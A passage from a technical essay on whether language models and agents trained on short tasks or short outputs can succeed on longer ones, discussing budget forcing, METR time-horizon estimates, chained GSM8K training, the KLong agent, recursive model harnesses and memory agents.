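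With one try, the trained model is more accurate than Qwen3 with two tries and less accurate than Qwen3 with four. Qwen3 would do about as well as the trained model if it could make a few separate attempts and always recognise the right answer. The gain could come from fitting several of Qwen3's attempts into one response, although better individual attempts would also explain it.

The test at 32,000 tokens exceeded the largest budget in the e3 training, but Qwen3-1.7B had already been post-trained before that, and Setlur and colleagues note that post-training for Qwen3 models used outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens. The final model may have been working at lengths it had handled before. So the result shows that training at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens can improve a model at 32,000, but it doesn't show that the model worked past the longest outputs in all its training.

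In the small-task experiments, which went further past the budget, extra tokens helped much more when the model had a reliable way to use them. Countdown models trained with limits of 512 or 1,024 tokens kept solving more problems at 8 to 16 times those limits. In multiplication, without the fine-tuning on checks, 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by at most 2 points.

### Forcing a model to continue

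A simple way to make responses longer is to prevent the model from stopping. Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with their s1 models in 2025, does this by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. It requires no further training, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do.

Budget forcing could therefore test for selection. If a base model improved as much with a few added "Waits" as it did after reinforcement learning, the training probably just taught it to keep going. Setlur and colleagues compared their model's ordinary responses with budget forcing that added "Wait" two to eight times. The model made better use of larger budgets when it responded normally. It seems to have learned something about when or how to continue that adding "Wait" doesn't provide.

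Budget forcing makes the model reconsider right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 60% of the time, and each added "Wait" leads it to correct 10% of its wrong answers and spoil 10% of its right ones. Accuracy falls to 58% after one "Wait" and approaches 50% after many. If adding "Wait" doesn't raise accuracy, that is weak evidence that the base model can't search, because a different prompt might work better.

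### What would distinguish the positions

Growth in response length during training is consistent with all the views of post-training. The model may be writing long answers more often, as it did with parity, or it may have learned to combine attempts and checks into a search it couldn't carry out before. The training algorithm can also lengthen responses even when the model learns nothing useful.

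Accuracy past the training budget could distinguish between these possibilities if researchers compare it with the base model's accuracy using the same number of tokens. Suppose the base model's responses average 8,000 tokens. A budget of 64,000 tokens allows about eight separate attempts, so the base model's pass@8 is the best score it could get from them, even with perfect checking. If the trained model levels off at or below that score, persistence and checking are enough to explain its gains.

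Post-training would be more likely to have built a new procedure if the trained model kept improving past that score in a single response, at lengths beyond those in every earlier training stage. The model would also have to use what it learned from one attempt in the next. And the base model would have to fall short when researchers prompt or force it to continue to the same length, since it might already be able to search this way but stop too soon.

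This test would be cleaner in the parity experiment, because the researchers know the longest answer in pretraining. They could train the pretrained model with reinforcement learning on the same 50-bit strings, then test it before and after that training on 100 bits, comparing only the long answers. If the long answers fail at the same point before and after, training changed how often the model used its procedure. If the trained model's long answers stay correct well past that point, training changed the procedure itself.

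## Whether agents trained on short tasks can carry out longer ones

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reading the results before it acts again. Software called a harness runs this loop. It controls what the model reads at each step, carries out the model's commands and may start further calls to the model. A better model, a better harness, or both can therefore enable an agent to manage a longer task.

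Measurements of released models show that agents now complete much longer tasks than they did a few years ago. But testing whether an agent works past its trained length requires experiments in which researchers know how long the training tasks were.

### The horizons of released models

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, currently six times each. It fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If t is the time a task takes a person and H is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

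P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

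To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. When METR announced its current task suite in January, it already noted that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026). The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend more on the details of the fit when few hard tasks remain. In a March post, METR reported that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

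METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

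### Why the trend can't show extrapolation

Developers don't publish the lengths of the tasks they train on. If a company trained one model on one-hour tasks and the next on ten-hour tasks, the horizon could grow tenfold without either model working past its trained length. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Most of METR's tasks up to May 2026 were of this kind, so they may closely resemble the tasks developers find easiest to train on.

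A longer horizon, measured in human time, doesn't necessarily mean that the agent runs for longer. METR points out that agents often write code in one go that a person would develop through repeated attempts. A model that got better at this could have a longer horizon while taking fewer steps.

The harness can also differ between models, because METR chooses a suitable one for each. *The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's open measurement problems.

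METR's trend may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks to argue that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Those tasks are messier than METR's, so each result could be right for the tasks it covers.

### What the 80% horizon adds

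Perhaps agents fail on long tasks simply because every minute of work brings the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Toby Ord proposed an analysis of this kind in 2025, in which an agent's success rate has a half-life. Whenever the task gets longer by H, the chance of success halves:

P(success) = 2^(−t/H).

This is the earlier p^n formula with human time in place of steps. Under this formula, success is 80% at t = 0.32H, so the 50% horizon should always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's estimates on its older task suite don't fit this ratio.

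| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 93 minutes |

The ratio for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain because the confidence interval for its 50% horizon runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. But all three ratios are above 3.1.

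One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had the same constant failure rate on every task, six runs of each task should all have the same result on at most about 7% of these tasks.

Such differences raise the ratio even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's success rate has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 2,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 14.5 minutes, mostly because of the harder tasks, and to 50% at about 98 minutes, which gives a ratio of about 6.8.

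The other reason for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is the fitted curve. In METR's formula, the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope β, which is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5. Because a single curve is fitted to all the tasks, failures on very short tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent does well on half-hour tasks.

In the discussion thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, one commenter notes that the 80% horizon in METR's results stayed between 27 and 32 minutes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon rose. By another reader's count, Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours, a pattern that no curve falling steadily with task length can fit.

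In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons in the table all fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in success rate can change the estimate substantially.

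Predictions far from the observed task lengths depend heavily on the choice of curve. For a task that takes a person 48 hours, ten times Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the logistic curve predicts 21% success, while a curve that assumes a constant failure rate predicts 0.1%.

If a model fails at a constant rate throughout a task, halving that rate would double both its 50% and 80% horizons. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only 8%. If these estimates are about right, a uniform drop in the failure rate doesn't fully explain the improvement. Opus 4.5 may be able to do some long tasks that GPT-5 always failed, though the cause could be new procedures or training on similar tasks.

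### Training on chains of school problems

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with known training lengths. It chained grade-school word problems from GSM8K much as *Composition-RL* did, with each answer supplying a number in the next problem and a reward only for the last answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They tested it on chains of up to eight. As a control, they used the same total computation to train another copy on single problems only.

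| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of up to 3 | Trained on chains of up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
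| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Training on chains of up to three problems more than doubled accuracy on chains of four and five, which is length generalization in depth. Accuracy stayed very low on longer chains. The smallest nonzero score is 0.25%, which suggests about 400 test chains at each length, so a score of 2.2% would mean only about nine correct chains.

Motwani and colleagues argue that solving each problem more reliably isn't enough to solve linked problems. The starting model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. It seems to have lost about half of its potential successes when it had to use one answer in the next problem. After training on chains of up to five problems, it solved 58.5% of pairs, about a fifth less than the 74% expected with independent errors. The improvement is substantial,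 but the starting model could already link two problems some of the time.

Motwani and colleagues also compared pass@k on chains of six, seven and eight problems. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems soon lost its advantage over the starting model as k grew, while the model trained on chains was still well ahead at 128 tries. They conclude that the model trained on chains had learned new capabilities.

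As in the earlier pass@k examples, greater reliability alone could produce the same gap. If training raised the chance of solving each problem and making the link to the next from 0.5 to 0.62, accuracy on chains of eight problems would rise from 0.4% to about 2.2%, which is the trained model's actual score. Pass@128 would rise from about 39% to about 94%.

The paper's own theory also explains gains past the trained length without a new skill. It gives the chance that the first j answers are all correct as

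s_j = p σ_j s_{j−1},

where p is the accuracy on a separate problem and σ_j is the reliability of whatever extra skill the j-th position needs. The proofs assume that training on shorter chains doesn't change σ_j. On that assumption, training on chains of up to five improves chains of six only because the model gets to the sixth problem with the right numbers more often.

The theory mainly explains why the training length should grow gradually. If a model trains only on full-length chains with an outcome reward, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with length. Starting with short chains avoids this. In the experiment, training only on chains of five lowered accuracy at that length from 3.6% to 1.5%. Mixing all five lengths from the start did even worse and cut accuracy on pairs to 12.7%. A drop that large may mean this training run went wrong, since the mixture included many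 problems the model could solve.

The model trained on chains also improved on other tests. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On propositional logic, its accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. These problems have no known number of steps, so the gains show transfer to other tasks rather than extrapolation in length. In all of these tests, the model wrote a single response, without the tools and feedback that an agent has.

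### Training on runs longer than the context window

KLong is a 106-billion-parameter agent for tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026, *KLong*) trained it mainly to reproduce machine learning papers. They first fine-tuned it on long runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These runs were too long for KLong's context window, so the team cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper to be reproduced at the start of every piece.

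This fine-tuning raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of paper reproduction, from 38.6 to 55.9. The average run grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Reinforcement learning followed with a time limit of 2 hours, then 4, then 6, and the score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 respectively.

Reinforcement learning probably improved KLong's work past that stage's own 6-hour limit, since the model's runs on the benchmark already averaged 8.9 hours beforehand. But the model had already been fine-tuned on pieces of extremely long runs from Claude, so KLong isn't a case of an agent trained only on short tasks. It does show that developers can train on very long runs directly, which is one way the horizons of commercial models could grow without extrapolation.

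Each piece also had to fit within the context window. At test time, the whole run is far longer than anything the model reads at once. As in training, the agent reads the task description, the paper and a limited part of its recent history, so its input at turn 700 can look much like its input at turn 70.

KLong's results on other benchmarks are weak evidence about longer tasks. It solved 314 of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before reinforcement learning, and 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7. By the team's own comparison, tasks in both benchmarks take about a tenth as many turns and a tenth as much running time as those in PaperBench.

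### Dividing the work among model calls

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested far greater extrapolation. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the model was trained to find two items in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and was tested on finding eight items in texts of 2 to 4 million tokens.

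The researchers compared a plain model with three harnesses and trained each set-up separately.

| Set-up | How it handles a long input |
|---|---|
| Plain model | Reads the whole input |
| Pi | Keeps the input in a file, uses terminal commands and can ask sub-agents for help |
| CodeAct | Stores the input as a variable and examines it with Python code |
| Recursive Language Model (RLM) | Works like CodeAct, but its code can also call the model on pieces of the input |

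The plain model often earned the highest reward on the short training tasks, but it improved much less on the long ones. The RLM's reward on the long tasks rose closely in step with its reward on the short ones. Some long inputs didn't fit in the plain model's context window, so the team had to stretch its position encoding, which may have further hurt its performance.

CodeAct did well on tasks that code alone can solve, such as following connections in a graph, because the same short program works for any input. It did worse when the model had to read and judge many passages. Pi could call sub-agents, but it often learned methods that suit only short inputs, such as reading a fixed number of sections or writing out long lists itself instead of using code.

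The RLM can handle such long inputs because it splits them into pieces and has a separate model call read each one. If each piece has 50,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens gives two pieces, and one of 4 million gives 80. The main model writes a loop that sends out the pieces, and Python repeats it as often as necessary. Each call reads 50,000 tokens however long the text is, and the main model reads only its own instructions and a summary of the results.

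Zhang and colleagues describe such a run as *locally in-distribution*, meaning that every call gets a prompt the model can already handle, even though the whole task is unlike those in training. Two measurements support this description. On a task with known answers for each part, individual calls were about as accurate in the long tests as in training. The main model's programs for long inputs also closely resembled successful programs from training.

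The system therefore extrapolates by dividing up the work. The trained model has learned a procedure for splitting an input, delegating the pieces and combining the answers, and that procedure works for new lengths, but Python carries out the repetition. When a model adds long numbers in a chain of thought, by contrast, it has to keep its own place through every column. A useful control would run the untrained model inside a fixed, hand-written program that splits the text and combines the answers. If that did equally well at 4 million tokens, training would have taught the model only to write such a program.

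The benefit didn't carry over well to unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on eight harder benchmarks, where the average score with the RLM rose from 15.3 to 22.3, but the plain model without any of this training scored 22.6. For Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model given the same kind of training, the average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

### Recovery, delegation and notes

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On the selection view, a base model can already notice and repair a failed program, and post-training makes it do so more often. On the construction view, the base model may be able to read an error message and edit a file, but not combine these steps into a search for the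 cause.

If success on longer tasks depends on the base model, researchers should measure how well that model recovers from mistakes before it is trained on short tasks. They could start the base agent halfway through a task with a known mistake in its work and count how often it finds and fixes the mistake. They would also have to vary how much of the history the agent can read, because seeing earlier errors can cause new ones, an effect called self-conditioning. A harness that hides old mistakes could therefore improve recovery without any change in the model.

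The models' use of delegation gives some support to each position. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B already delegated to copies of itself in 43% of its runs, so it had the basic ability. Training on the short tasks left this share about the same but raised the average number of calls per run from 87 to 214. In the weaker Qwen3-30B, the same training reduced the share of runs with delegation from 50% to 36%. The effect of post-training evidently depended on the starting model.

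Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B to delegate. They fine-tuned it on about 8,000 example runs of the main model, using artificial tasks and hints that Claude Opus 5.5 helped design. Some of these tasks supplied ready-made answers to the delegated calls, so training on them covered only how to divide the work. The resulting model, RLM-27B, delegated in 97% of its runs and averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks.

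The team then gave RLM-27B sequences of four tasks, in which it had to solve each task to receive the next. It had solved 97.5% of these tasks when given them separately, so if its errors were independent, it would complete about 90% of the sequences. It completed 55.2% of them. The team had picked tasks that the model did well on, so 97.5% may overstate how reliably it solves them, but the gap is still large. By default, the model worked through all four tasks in one growing history.

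RLM-27B was meant to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the whole agent. A hint to do this lowered its success rate to 47.2%, while fine-tuning on examples raised it to 77.5%. Since the hint didn't help, RLM-27B probably couldn't already use this procedure well, which favours the view that fine-tuning built it, though another prompt might have worked better. The same fine-tuning didn't help the original Qwen3.8-27B, whose success rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved only 57.7% of the tasks when given them separately, so it wasn't reliable enough on single tasks for delegation to work.

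Keeping notes is another way to carry a long task through a short context. A memory agent reads a piece of the input, updates a set of notes, discards the piece and continues. If m_i is the set of notes after piece x_i, then

m_i = f(m_{i−1}, x_i),

and the agent answers from the last set of notes. MemAgent and MEM1, both from 2025, use reinforcement learning to train agents with a memory. Liu and colleagues cite MEM1 as an example of an agent that operates with constant memory, however long its task.

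Each call to a memory agent can stay within the trained length, as with the RLM. But the RLM can process its 80 pieces independently, while a memory agent has to preserve early facts through every later update. Small losses add up, as errors do over many steps. A fact that survives each update with probability 0.999 has only about a 61% chance of surviving 500 updates. Success at hundreds of updates after training on only a few would therefore show that the agent can repeat a step very reliably, even though the harness runs the loop.

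Pretraining data includes many summaries, so a defender of selection would expect the base model to take usable notes once the harness prompts it to. A defender of construction would expect it to summarise each piece well but lose the facts it needs later, until training rewards it for the final answer. The earlier comparison of single steps with whole problems would help to decide between them. If the rate at which the base model preserves a fact through one update predicts its success over hundreds of updates, it already had the whole procedure. If it fails much sooner than that rate predicts, training has to add more than careful summarising.
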